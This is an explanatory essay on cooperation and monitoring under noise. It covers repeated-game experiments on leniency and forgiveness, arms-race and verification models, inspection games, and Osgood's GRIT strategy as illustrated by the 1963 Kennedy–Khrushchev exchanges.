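Fudenberg and colleagues recruited 384 people at Harvard for an experiment in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's move. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, so the ratio of benefit to cost was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. At each ratio, some groups played with an error rate of one move in eight. At the highest ratio, other groups played with one error in sixteen moves or none. Each person played roughly eight to eleven matches, never met the same partner twice, and earned $22 on average.

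The study distinguishes leniency from forgiveness. A lenient player keeps cooperating after the partner's first defection. A forgiving player may punish at once but later returns to cooperation. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient. A player who overlooks the first defection and defects forever after the second is lenient but not forgiving. The table gives the results for the last four matches, when players had some experience.

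| Benefit-cost ratio | Error rate | Cooperative moves | Kept cooperating after a first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(The article gives both figures for leniency at the lowest ratio.)

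At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated least. At a ratio of 4, one error in sixteen moves did not measurably reduce cooperation, but one in eight reduced it by about a quarter. Leniency was much more common with errors than without. Many players wrote afterwards that they had taken a partner's first defection for an accident. They were less ready to stop punishing once they had started. In a separate test, each player could give money to a stranger, and those who gave more were no more lenient in the game. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore think that players were lenient mostly for strategic reasons rather than out of kindness.

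A record of moves doesn't reveal which rule a player was following. Two people who cooperate throughout an error-free match might both be using tit-for-tat, or both be ready to punish a defection forever. Errors help researchers tell the rules apart because players then have to respond to defections. Fudenberg and colleagues listed 20 candidate rules, some suggested by the players' own descriptions, and assumed that each player stuck to one rule but sometimes slipped in applying it. They calculated how likely each rule was to produce each player's choices, then found the mix of rules that made the group's choices most likely, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. The method recovered the mix well in a test on simulated players whose rules the researchers knew.

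At a ratio of 4 and one error in eight, an estimated 23% of players always defected, 20% played tit-for-two-tats and only 7% played tit-for-tat. Another 12% waited for two defections in a row and then punished twice. With one error in sixteen, 42% waited for three defections in a row. Nobody appeared to use Pavlov when the error rate was one in eight, though it is an equilibrium at a ratio of 4. Most of the leniency came from players who counted defections rather than forgiving at random as generous tit-for-tat does.

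A rival can exploit players who count defections before retaliating. Against the mix of players in the experiment, someone who defected in the first round and then followed a lenient rule would have earned slightly more than anyone did. At a ratio of 4, the best such rule was tit-for-two-tats, and the best players earned only 0.2% less. At a ratio of 2, the best was to defect forever after three consecutive rounds with a defection, and the best players earned about 5% less. Almost nobody tried defecting first and then playing leniently. Because the gains were so small, the experiment is a weak test of whether leniency invites cheating.

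At the highest ratio, tit-for-two-tats earned the most of the rules in use, about 29.7 points a match. Tit-for-tat earned only 2% less despite the long cycles of retaliation described earlier, because matches lasted about eight rounds and most partners were lenient enough to end a cycle. Constant defectors earned 21 points, nearly 30% less than the best players. Even so, 16% of players at this ratio defected in more than 85% of their rounds, so they had little chance to discover that cooperation earned more.

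### When the signal gets worse

In that experiment players could see which of them had defected, but not why. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, used a signal more like the price in a Green-Porter cartel. Both students in a pair saw the same number, which averaged 20 if both cooperated, 18 if one defected and 16 if both did. The number varied randomly around these averages, more in some treatments than in others. After each round the match had a 90% chance of continuing. Of two further groups, one had no signal and the other changed partners every round.

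The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, where 0% is the payoff from constant mutual defection and 100% is the payoff from constant mutual cooperation. The middle column shows the most that self-interested players could achieve in an equilibrium that treats both alike.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Theoretical maximum | What players achieved |
|---|---|---|
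| 0 | 100% | 85% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 77% |
| 5.7 | 49% | 70% |
| 14.1 | 0% | 47% |
| No signal | 0% | 27% |
| New partner every round | 0% | 42% |

Players cooperated less when the signal was noisier, as the theory predicts. They fell short of the theoretical maximum when the signal was good and exceeded it when the signal was poor. They probably hadn't exceeded it by finding a better way to punish each other, since people who changed partners every round, and so could not punish anyone, still captured 42% of the gain from cooperation. Some people cooperate without a selfish reason to, and Aoyagi and Fréchette chose payoffs that encourage it.

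The theory did better at predicting where a long relationship would help. By the last match, 85% of players opened with cooperation in the three treatments where an equilibrium could support it, compared with 41% in the other three. Payoffs in the two groups of treatments had started out almost the same, so the difference developed as players gained experience.

Most players seem to have used a single cutoff, cooperating if the latest number was above it and defecting if it was below. They therefore stopped punishing after one good number, whereas a cartel in the Green-Porter theory punishes for a fixed number of rounds. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* also tested the theory in a laboratory and found stronger evidence for permanent price wars than for temporary ones. The two experiments don't settle how long people punish when they share one ambiguous signal.

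### Shared and private signals

In theory, cooperation is much harder with private signals than with shared ones. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested this with 206 people at New York University. The average payoffs from each pair of moves were the same in every treatment, and each match again had a 90% chance of continuing after every round. Under noisy monitoring, each signal of a player's move was wrong 10% of the time. These are the cooperation rates in the last four matches of each session:

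| What each player saw | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The other's actual move | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy signals of both moves, shared | 73% | 58% |
| A noisy signal of the other's move only | 61% | 46% |

People with private signals cooperated about as often as people who saw every move correctly. Yet the known equilibria that support such cooperation require players to randomise in exact proportions, which hardly anyone would work out in a laboratory. These players also opened with cooperation significantly more often than people do in games played only once, so an inclination to be nice to strangers does not explain their behaviour alone.

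It is harder to explain why people cooperated more with shared noisy signals than with perfect ones. The difference was statistically significant over all rounds, but Aoyagi and Fréchette had found that noise reduced cooperation, and Fudenberg and colleagues had found that a small amount of noise had no significant effect. The effect of a little noise on overall cooperation therefore seems to depend on details of the experimental design.

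The experiments agree more on how people adapt to noise. The most common cooperative strategies were all lenient when players got noisy signals, whether shared or private, but none was lenient when players saw every move correctly. Leniency remained among the main findings of the published article (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette 2019). Similarly, in the 2009 experiment, the noisier the signal was, the worse a reading had to be before players punished.

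The 2015 analysis found that once punishment had begun, players with private signals were less forgiving than players with shared ones. By that stage, a player who saw only their own signal could hardly tell whether the other player was hostile, retaliating or ready to make peace.

This leniency conflicts with one prediction of the theory. In the simplest strategies of the kind Ely and Välimäki constructed, a player cooperates more often after a good signal than after a bad one, by just enough to make cheating unprofitable. With the payoffs used here, the gap between the two cooperation rates must be 29 percentage points if signals are perfect and 37 points if 10% are wrong. Noise hides part of the effect of cheating, so the reaction to each signal has to be stronger. Aoyagi and colleagues found that people reacted less to noisy signals than to perfect ones, and they cite an experiment by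 Matsushima and Toyama (2013) in which people also reacted less when there was more noise. Reacting less to unreliable signals is sensible if the other player is probably honest, but it weakens the deterrent to cheating.

Learning about an error afterwards can also change how people play. Aoyagi and Fréchette describe a 2002 experiment by Feinberg and Snyder in which players saw only their own payoffs, which the experimenters occasionally altered. Players colluded less when the experimenters never disclosed the alterations than when they disclosed them later. Disclosure could clear a partner who had seemed to cheat.

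### One coin more than you received

Real rivals can often choose how much to restrain themselves. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002), participants could give away between 0 and 10 coins in each of 53 rounds, and each coin was worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. The partner was a computer program whose pauses imitated a person's. One version played tit-for-tat, copying the participant's last gift, and the other gave one coin more. In the noisy treatments, the computer took two coins off a gift in eight of the rounds and told only the giver. The analysis covers 184 of the 205 participants.

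Without noise, participants gave the strict program 7.6 coins on average and the generous one 6.8, a difference that could be due to chance. With noise, they gave the strict program only 4.6 to 5.5 coins, depending on whose gifts the computer reduced, but still gave the generous one 6.3 to 6.8. They also judged the strict program less kind and more selfish with noise, while their opinion of the generous one hardly changed. The generous program's extra coin seems to have kept an occasional small gift from looking deliberate.

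Averaged over all treatments, the generous program ended each round with about 8.0 guilders, against 7.9 for the strict version. Participants ended each round with about 1.1 guilders more when the program was generous, so nearly all of the gain went to them. Generosity suits a player who wants the highest payoff, but a state that fears falling behind its rival may reject it. Van Lange and colleagues warn that generosity is risky where people want to beat each other, and that groups tend to deal with each other more competitively than individuals do.

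All the errors in this experiment made a partner look meaner than intended. In an earlier experiment by the same team, errors went in both directions, and the generous program did not draw more cooperation from participants than the strict one. Generosity may also stop working when errors are very frequent. In Kollock's simulations, when noise affected at least half of the rounds, the rule that gave slightly less than it received did best.

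### From students to governments

Experiments with students playing for small sums provide useful evidence on questions that diplomatic records can't answer. Historians seldom know what each government saw, how often its sources were wrong or how much it valued the future. An experimenter sets all three and can then change one of them. The leniency in the studies at Harvard and New York University probably doesn't come from training in game theory, since many players explained it in everyday terms, as giving a partner the benefit of the doubt.

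The small stakes make it hard to draw further conclusions about governments. A player who was cheated once in the Harvard experiment lost 2 points, or about 7 cents, and the match went on. A government that overlooks a first violation may fall too far behind to recover, as Fearon objected, so it has much more reason to respond early.

Governments also have to estimate the error rates, which the Harvard players were given in their instructions. The players acted alone and took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision. A government's response passes through agencies, legislatures and allies, which may correct a hasty reading of the evidence or make it harder to withdraw an accusation. The players could also learn from one partner and start afresh with the next, whereas two nuclear powers have to learn while dealing with each other.

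Comparisons between treatments are therefore a safer guide to how governments behave than the percentages are. The 59% rate of cooperative moves with one error in eight is specific to those payoffs and players. The finding that people with private signals have more trouble making peace after a punishment is more likely to hold for officials, because they are at least as unsure of what the other side believes.

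## What do arms-race models say when a rival's buildup is hard to detect?

In most of the experiments, a player could only cooperate or defect, but a state also decides how much to arm, and its rival may learn the amount late or misjudge it. In the 1980s, George Downs and David Rocke studied how a state can slow an arms race under these conditions. Political scientists have since asked why rivals don't remove this uncertainty by allowing inspections.

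### Slowing a race with or without talks

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compared three ways to slow an arms race. A state can change its own forces unilaterally, whatever the rival does. It can also negotiate limits or bargain tacitly, using its own actions instead of formal negotiation to influence the rival's policy. The paper draws its examples from races that did not lead to war, such as those between Britain and France in 1840–66 and between Argentina and Chile in 1890–1902, so it leaves out the races in which restraint failed most badly.

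Downs and colleagues classified arms races by what each side prefers. In a race, each state would rather escalate together with its rival (P) than cut its arms alone (S). Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma meet this condition, but chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides, does not. They add that some of the excluded games can also produce a race when information is imperfect, because a state that would never knowingly arm against a restrained rival may wrongly believe that the rival is arming.

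Intelligence also affects the length of a round. If a state can learn of a rival's move and answer it within a week, Downs and colleagues would treat the race as a game played once a week. By the same reasoning, slower intelligence makes rounds longer and future payoffs less important. Suppose a state values next year's payoff at 70% of this year's. If its rival needs a year to discover cheating, the discount factor δ is 0.7, well above the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation under the standard payoffs. If discovery takes two years, δ falls to 0.7², or 0.49, and the state does better by cheating.

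Downs and colleagues considered four sources of uncertainty, each with a familiar example from history:

- Misrepresentation: in the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted of long-range missiles that the Soviet Union did not have.
- Imperfect intelligence: British politicians in the nineteenth century repeatedly took fright at French naval building, and the free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden argued that they exaggerated it.
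- Misinterpretation: John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, tended to explain friendly Soviet acts as signs of weakness.
- Weak internal control: in the political scientist Graham Allison's account, President Kennedy had wanted American missiles out of Turkey before the Cuban missile crisis, and then found them still there. Other researchers dispute this account.

A state that acts unilaterally doesn't have to interpret its rival's actions, but the effect on the rival is still hard to predict. Suppose one side builds defences that make each of the other side's weapons 10% less effective. The other side now needs about 10% more weapons to do the same damage, which costs it about 10% more. If it responds by aiming for 10% less damage, it buys about the same number of weapons as before. If it lowers its target by only 5%, it buys more weapons, and if it lowers it by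 15%, it buys fewer. The defences can therefore speed up the race or slow it down, depending on how much the rival lowers its target when damage becomes more expensive.

### A simulated arms race

Slow progress in formal talks made tacit bargaining attractive in the 1980s. In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that the United States temporarily take half its nuclear forces out of use. It would send half its submarines to the Antarctic, bury half its Minuteman missile silos under 20 metres of earth and put half its bombers into storage. If the Soviet Union did the same within six weeks, both cuts would become permanent.

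Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, used a computer simulation to compare ways of making such gestures. Two states choose new levels of arms each turn. The cost of an increase rises faster than its size, because very large increases strain industry and are politically difficult. Each state therefore has a best rate of increase regardless of its rival's level, and both start the simulation building at that rate.

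In Downs and Rocke's model, state A tries to slow an arms race without knowing which of three strategies its rival, B, is using. A reciprocal B copies A's last change. A stubborn B keeps building at its old rate. A cautious B answers a cut with a smaller cut, halfway between A's last change and B's own. Downs and Rocke compared seven strategies for A against every mixture of these possibilities, in a base case and in three variants that each changed one assumption, for example by halving the benefit of arms.

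An invented example of the same kind shows what is at stake. Measure arms in units of, say, ten missiles, and let each state's score in a round be

6 × (own addition − rival's addition) − own addition − ½ × (own addition)².

The first term depends only on a state's lead over its rival. That fits the realist school of international relations, which holds that power is relative and can never be achieved mutually (O'Neill, 1990, *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*). A state scores most by adding 5 units, whatever the rival does. If both add 5, their additions cancel out and each scores −17.5, whereas each scores 0 if neither adds any. If one adds 5 and the other adds nothing, the first scores 12.5 and the second scores −30. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with many possible degrees of defection.

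Now A cuts its building from 5 units to 3 and keeps it there.

| Round | A adds | Stubborn B adds | Cautious B adds | Reciprocal B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3.25 | 3 |

A loses 2 points a round from the cut and gains 6 points for every unit that B stops building. By the end of round 5, A has lost 8 points against a stubborn rival but gained 17.5 against a cautious one and 28 against a reciprocal one.

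Even a very suspicious state may find a small cut worthwhile, because small cuts sacrifice much less than large ones. A lasting cut of c units loses A ½c² points a round and gains it 6c points if B matches it. Once B has had time to respond, the cut is worthwhile if the chance of a match is at least c/12, which is about 8% for a cut of 1 unit and 42% for a complete stop.

The drawback is that small gestures and cautious responses to them are hard to detect. Suppose A's estimate of B's building has a standard error of 1 unit. After round 3, A has to tell a cautious rival, which adds 4 units, from a stubborn one, which adds 5. If A draws the line at 4.5, it will mistake a cautious rival for a stubborn one 31% of the time. If A waits two more rounds and averages its estimates, the error rate falls to 11%, but A loses another 4 points if B is stubborn.

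A state may estimate its rival's arms well and still not know what the rival wants. Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, a study for the RAND Corporation, imagined a Soviet Union that was behind the United States, wanted superiority and was about to replace its older weapons. Such a state has good reason to offer limits on the older weapons and accept full inspection of them. It gives up little, reduces American suspicion, and behaves in the negotiations much as a state that wants stability would. In the terms of the simulation, a stubborn rival can pass for a reciprocal one by cutting weapons it no longer needs. A state should therefore consider which weapons its rival gave up, as well as how many.

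Because Downs and Rocke started both states at their best rate of building, a failed gesture could not make the race much worse. They considered this starting point a harmless simplification, but it makes the simulation of little use for studying two states that are already holding back, whose main danger is sliding into a race.

### How much of a suspected buildup to answer

Downs and Rocke's 1990 book, *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, covers how to maintain agreements as well as how to slow arms races. A state that wants to preserve an agreement must decide whether to answer a suspected buildup in full, in part or not at all. The invented example can show the consequences of each choice.

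Downs and Rocke also included biased perception in their simulation. If two states have agreed to add nothing, each consistently overestimates the other's building by half a unit. Downs and Rocke cite psychologists who found that people overrate their own share of joint work. They judged that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible and that a smaller one would be "historically naive".

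If both states match what they see, but each sees the other add half a unit more than it really does, they end up in an arms race. At first neither is building, but each sees half a unit and adds half a unit. In the next round each sees a full unit and adds that. After ten rounds both are building at 5 units a round, the full speed of the race, although neither ever meant to build more than the other.

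If each state matches only a share r of the buildup it sees, each state's additions level off at r / [2(1 − r)] units, where they equal r times what the other state sees. But a weaker response also deters less cheating. For a patient rival, the first small addition is worth 6 points per unit in extra lead and costs 1 point, a net gain of 5. The response takes back 6r points, so r must be at least 5/6 to deter all cheating.

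| Share of the suspected buildup answered | Rate at which two honest states end up building | Score of each per round | Rate at which a patient cheat would build |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| One half | 0.5 | −0.6 | 2 |
| Five sixths | 2.5 | −5.6 | 0 |
| Nine tenths | 4.5 | −14.6 | 0 |
| All | 5 | −17.5 | 0 |

If each state matches only five sixths of the buildup it sees, cheating still brings no gain, and two honest states lose about a third as much as they would by matching each other fully. Matching half would reduce honest states' losses further, but a cheating state could then build 2 units a round and face only 1 in response.

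When arms are less valuable, a milder response can deter cheating. If a unit of lead is worth 3 points instead of 6, a two-thirds response is enough, and two honest states that respond this way end up building only 1 unit a round.

A threshold can also absorb small errors. Suppose each state ignores anything it sees up to 1 unit and answers only the excess. Two honest states each see half a unit, ignore it and build nothing. If A once overestimates B by a further unit, it sees 1.5 and adds 0.5. B sees this as 1 unit and ignores it, so the buildup stops. This works only if the states answer just the excess. If A responded to the whole 1.5 units, B would see 2 and add 2, A would see 2.5, and the race would resume.

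Each extra unit of cheating beyond the threshold draws a full unit in response, which is enough to deter it. Cheating within the threshold draws no response, so a rival who knows the rule can add half a unit a round, which looks like 1 unit to the other side. The victim loses 3 points a round, far less than the 17.5 it would lose in a race. But the additions accumulate, and after 20 rounds the rival is 10 units ahead. A threshold is a reasonable choice for weapons that matter only in large numbers and a poor one where a small secret stock could be decisive.

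### Why rivals refuse inspections

All these strategies are ways to cope with poor information. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) criticises earlier work on verification, including the 1990 book, for assuming that monitoring would miss some cheating. A state can prove that it is not arming by giving the other side enough access to its territory. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on its armed forces in 2016, so the rewards for doing this would be large. Fear of cheating therefore can't fully explain why states so rarely limit their arms. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse access because inspectors would also learn things that help the other side in a war or an arms race.

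In one model, state A can monitor and state B can arm. In each round, A either starts a costly conflict, which may be a war or an arms race, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can then secretly invest in arms at a cost k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and both sides notice a success at once. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability q, which is higher when B is open. But openness may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

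A deal must first deter B from cheating, which requires

δ[λ + (1 − λ)q]G ≥ δλD − k.

G is the total value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, and it limits how much A can offer B for complying. D is how much better off B would be if it armed successfully than if it were caught. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is what B expects to gain from trying to arm. Coe and Vaynman call this condition the transparency requirement.

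In one example, a dispute is worth 100 points and δ is 0.99. A conflict would give A 55 points and B 40, so a deal would save 5. If B arms successfully, it can get 70, so D is 30. B loses 0.2 points in each round it invests. If an investment has a 5% chance of succeeding, B complies if A would detect an attempt at least 22% of the time. If the chance of success is 10%, the detection rate must be at least 51%.

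Suppose A can achieve only 20% with satellites and spies and so needs inspections. B then has to worry that A will use what its inspectors learn to start a conflict on better terms, and A has to worry that B will throw the inspectors out and arm. The deal must be worth at least as much to each side as these alternatives. With a 10% chance of success, this holds only if inspections raise A's prospects in a conflict from 55 points to no more than about 57.2, a limit called the security requirement. The table assumes that whatever A gains in a conflict, B loses.

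| A's gain in a conflict per 10 points of extra detection | Detection rate needed to deter B | Highest detection rate that is safe for B | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 55% | 64% | Yes |
| 1 | 60% | 42% | No |

In the last row, B would have to accept more inspection than is safe, so the states fight or race even though both would prefer a deal.

Coe and Vaynman conclude from the first row that if inspections revealed nothing else of military use, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But they assume that rounds are short, so an investment is unlikely to succeed before A can react. In the example, if B had more than about a 17% chance of arming within a single round, even certain detection would not deter it. Perfect inspection is therefore not enough to deter a breakout, a secret violation that gains a decisive advantage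 before the other side can respond.

Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, so B never faces punishment if it complies. They note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because B may suffer even if it complies. This risk lowers the reward for compliance, as it does in the Green-Porter cartel.

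### Iraq, the interwar treaties and the Cold War

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely to end programmes for weapons of mass destruction that Iraq had suspended by 1996. Iraq had obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. Inspectors had to examine the office because it was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam. The United States was meanwhile supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, conclude that Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect the regime, not to hide weapons.

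American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. If an innocent Iraq and a guilty one would both have kept inspectors away from the palaces, the obstruction was no evidence either way. The model does not cover this inference. In it, both states know how dangerous inspections are to the side that admits them, but the United States was largely unaware of the danger to Iraq.

Coe and Vaynman also claim that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would not have happened. Iraq's behaviour supports the claim about inspections better than the claim about the war. The US was already trying to remove Saddam, so it might not have wanted a deal that kept him in power. In that case the two sides were closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma.

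Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of one "from one source or another" before long. States could therefore sign the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections. Aircraft factories and conscripts could move quickly from civilian to military use, so limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how low its stocks of war material were, and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

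Inspections of this kind could work. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after 1919, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that the method had been effective. But Germany had lost a war and had little choice, and no victor accepted the same treatment.

During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count its rival's missile silos without the rival's help.

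Satellites could not track the smaller missiles on mobile launchers that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was meant to ban. In the 1980–83 talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials came to realise they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the 1985–87 talks, the United States proposed access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without exposing the details of other missiles. The Soviet leadership decided that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken its forces.

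The new inspection plan is good evidence that the design of monitoring can make a deal possible. But Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power in the Soviet Union between the two rounds, in 1985, and he may have wanted a deal more than his predecessors did. We can't separate the two explanations by comparing the rounds.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases are important. But there are only three settings, and Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety. They can show that the problem arises in very different circumstances, but not how often fear of inspections was decisive.

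States can reduce the danger by using a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides must trust that the inspector is impartial and that spies have not infiltrated it, and Iraq had reason to doubt this. States can also limit what is inspected. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for an attack, so a more thorough deal might have been impossible.

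### Inspectors who announce their alarm rule

Once a state has admitted inspectors, they need a rule for when to accuse it of a violation. Mathematicians study this problem as an inspection game, which *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines as a contest between an inspector and a state that may want to break its obligations. The state can choose how to cheat and can tamper with the data, knowing how the inspector will judge them, whereas ordinary statistics treats the data as given.

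Suppose the state in the first section's suspicion-score example can now choose how large a violation to commit, and a larger violation raises its average score more. The state gains 4 points from an undetected violation that raises the average by 2, and 2 points from a violation half that size. It loses 6 points whenever there is an alarm, whether or not it is guilty.

| Violations to deter | Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate (α) |
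|---|---|---|
| Those that raise the score by 2 | 2.23 | 1.3% |
| Those that raise it by 1 | 1.53 | 6.3% |
| All, however small | 0.88 | 19% |

An inspector who guards only against the large violation can set a high threshold and rarely accuse an honest state. But the state will then commit the smaller violation, which that threshold catches only about one time in nine. Deterring both produces about five times as many false alarms. Deterring every violation would mean accusing an honest state in nearly one round in five, so an inspector may reasonably prefer to tolerate the smallest ones.

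The inspector also gains by committing to a rule in advance. *Inspection games*, a chapter in a handbook of game theory, calls this leadership. Like the members of the Green-Porter cartel, an inspector has to act on alarms it believes to be false, because otherwise the state could cheat without consequence. A binding promise to act whenever the announced threshold is crossed makes the inspector's threat believable.

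## Can small unilateral steps restart cooperation between rivals?

A rule for answering suspected violations is of little use to two states already in an arms race, because neither is showing any restraint for the rule to protect. Each might prefer to stop, but neither wants to hold back alone. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side begin anyway, with steps small enough that it would not be seriously harmed if its rival ignored them. He called the plan graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

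### Osgood's procedure

Osgood took the idea of unilateral initiatives from the arms race. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports that he found hope in the way rivals build up their arms in turn. One side takes a step without asking the other, the other responds, and the steps grow. Osgood wanted rivals to use the same sequence to reduce their arms.

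He expected the rival to distrust a friendly gesture, because people judge the same act differently depending on who does it. Troops stationed near a border look like a precaution to the side that sent them and a threat to the other. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, listed ten rules that were meant to make a conciliatory act safe to attempt and hard to explain away. They amount to the following procedure:

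1. Announce a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and don't mix it with threats.
2. Take a small step on the announced date, whatever the rival has done. The rival should be able to check it.
3. Invite the rival to respond, but let it choose how. Osgood thought that an exact demand would imply a threat, and that the rival's own voluntary act would do most to soften its attitude.
4. Keep enough nuclear and conventional force to answer an attack.
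5. Take larger steps if the rival responds. If it doesn't, continue for a considerable time with steps of about the same size.
6. Vary the weapons and regions involved, so that no one position becomes weak.

Osgood also warned against opening with a large concession, which the rival could take for a loss of nerve.

### What GRIT adds to generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat and GRIT both leave some defections unpunished, but they differ in how they restart cooperation once it has stopped. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and have fallen into mutual defection, earning 1 point a round each. If A cooperates once and then goes back to copying B, the two begin to alternate, because B cooperates just as A defects. If A cooperates twice in a row, both cooperate from the second round on and earn 3 points a round each. A gives up 1 point in the first round and gains 2 in every later round,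 but only if it cooperates again before B has responded. A generous tit-for-tat player who forgives one defection in three at random would also restore cooperation, but would need eight rounds on average.

GRIT also breaks restraint into small steps. In the previous section's invented arms race, each state adds 5 units a round, and A gains 6 points for every unit that B stops building. Suppose A cuts its building by one unit at a time and makes the next cut only after B has matched the last one.

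| A's building falls | A's loss per round if B does not match the cut | Chance of a match that makes the cut worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| from 5 to 4 | 0.5 | 8% |
| from 4 to 3 | 1.5 | 25% |
| from 3 to 2 | 2.5 | 42% |
| from 2 to 1 | 3.5 | 58% |
| from 1 to 0 | 4.5 | 75% |

If B never responds, A loses half a point a round, compared with 12.5 points if it had stopped all building at once. Each further cut requires more confidence in B, which A can gain from B's earlier responses.

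A small step that gives up little is easy for a deceiver to take too. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A sincerely wants to slow the race. If a hostile A would make the same gesture nine times out of ten, seeing it raises B's estimate only to 22%. If a hostile A would make it only one time in ten, the estimate rises to 71%. Ten gestures of the first kind in a row would raise the estimate to 42%, but only if a hostile A would decide afresh each time. A rival that planned the whole series as a trick would win B's trust while giving up almost nothing.

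From the 1970s on, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested parts of the plan in the laboratory, mostly by having people play games such as the prisoner's dilemma against a partner whose moves he controlled. People tended to cooperate more when the partner announced a cooperative intention and then acted on it, and a partner that could retaliate was better protected against exploitation. These experiments support rules 1, 2 and 4. They are weaker evidence that a government would keep to rule 5, because the scripted partner faced no political consequences, such as losing an election, when its gestures went unanswered.

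### The summer of 1963

Osgood thought that governments had tried his strategy properly only once, between June and November 1963. President Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. On 10 June, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington. He said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, adding, "We will not be the first to resume" (Kennedy 1963, *American University Commencement*).

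| Date in 1963 | Move |
|---|---|
| 10 June | Kennedy praises Soviet achievements, announces test-ban talks in Moscow and makes the pledge on atmospheric tests. |
| 15 June | Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev welcomes the pledge and says he has ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. |
| 20 June | The two governments agree to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". |
| 25 July | American, British and Soviet negotiators initial the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. |
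| 5 August | The three governments sign the treaty. |
| 20 September | Kennedy proposes a joint expedition to the moon at the United Nations. |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union. |
| 17 October | With both governments' support, the UN General Assembly calls on states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. |

The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 26 July Khrushchev praised Kennedy's speech to Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, as the best by any president since Roosevelt. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* recounts that at home the Columbus Dispatch called it an "appeasement cue". Osgood judged that each side had answered most of the other's moves, roughly in proportion, and that people in both countries had warmed to each other. The Russians called the approach "the policy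 of mutual example".

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave the episode its usual name in his 1967 article "The Kennedy Experiment". He read it as a partial test of the theory that gestures can reduce hostility, which then makes negotiation easier. Etzioni thought the process slowed in the autumn, before Kennedy's assassination on 22 November, because the American government stopped pushing it. In his account, officials feared that the initiatives were raising Western hopes for more agreements too quickly. Allies also objected, West Germany above all, and an election year was approaching.

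Etzioni probably dated the end too early. The Belfer Center points to later reciprocal steps that he missed, on military budgets, troops and the production of nuclear explosives. In April 1964, during Johnson's presidency, the two governments announced on the same day cuts in their production of bomb material.

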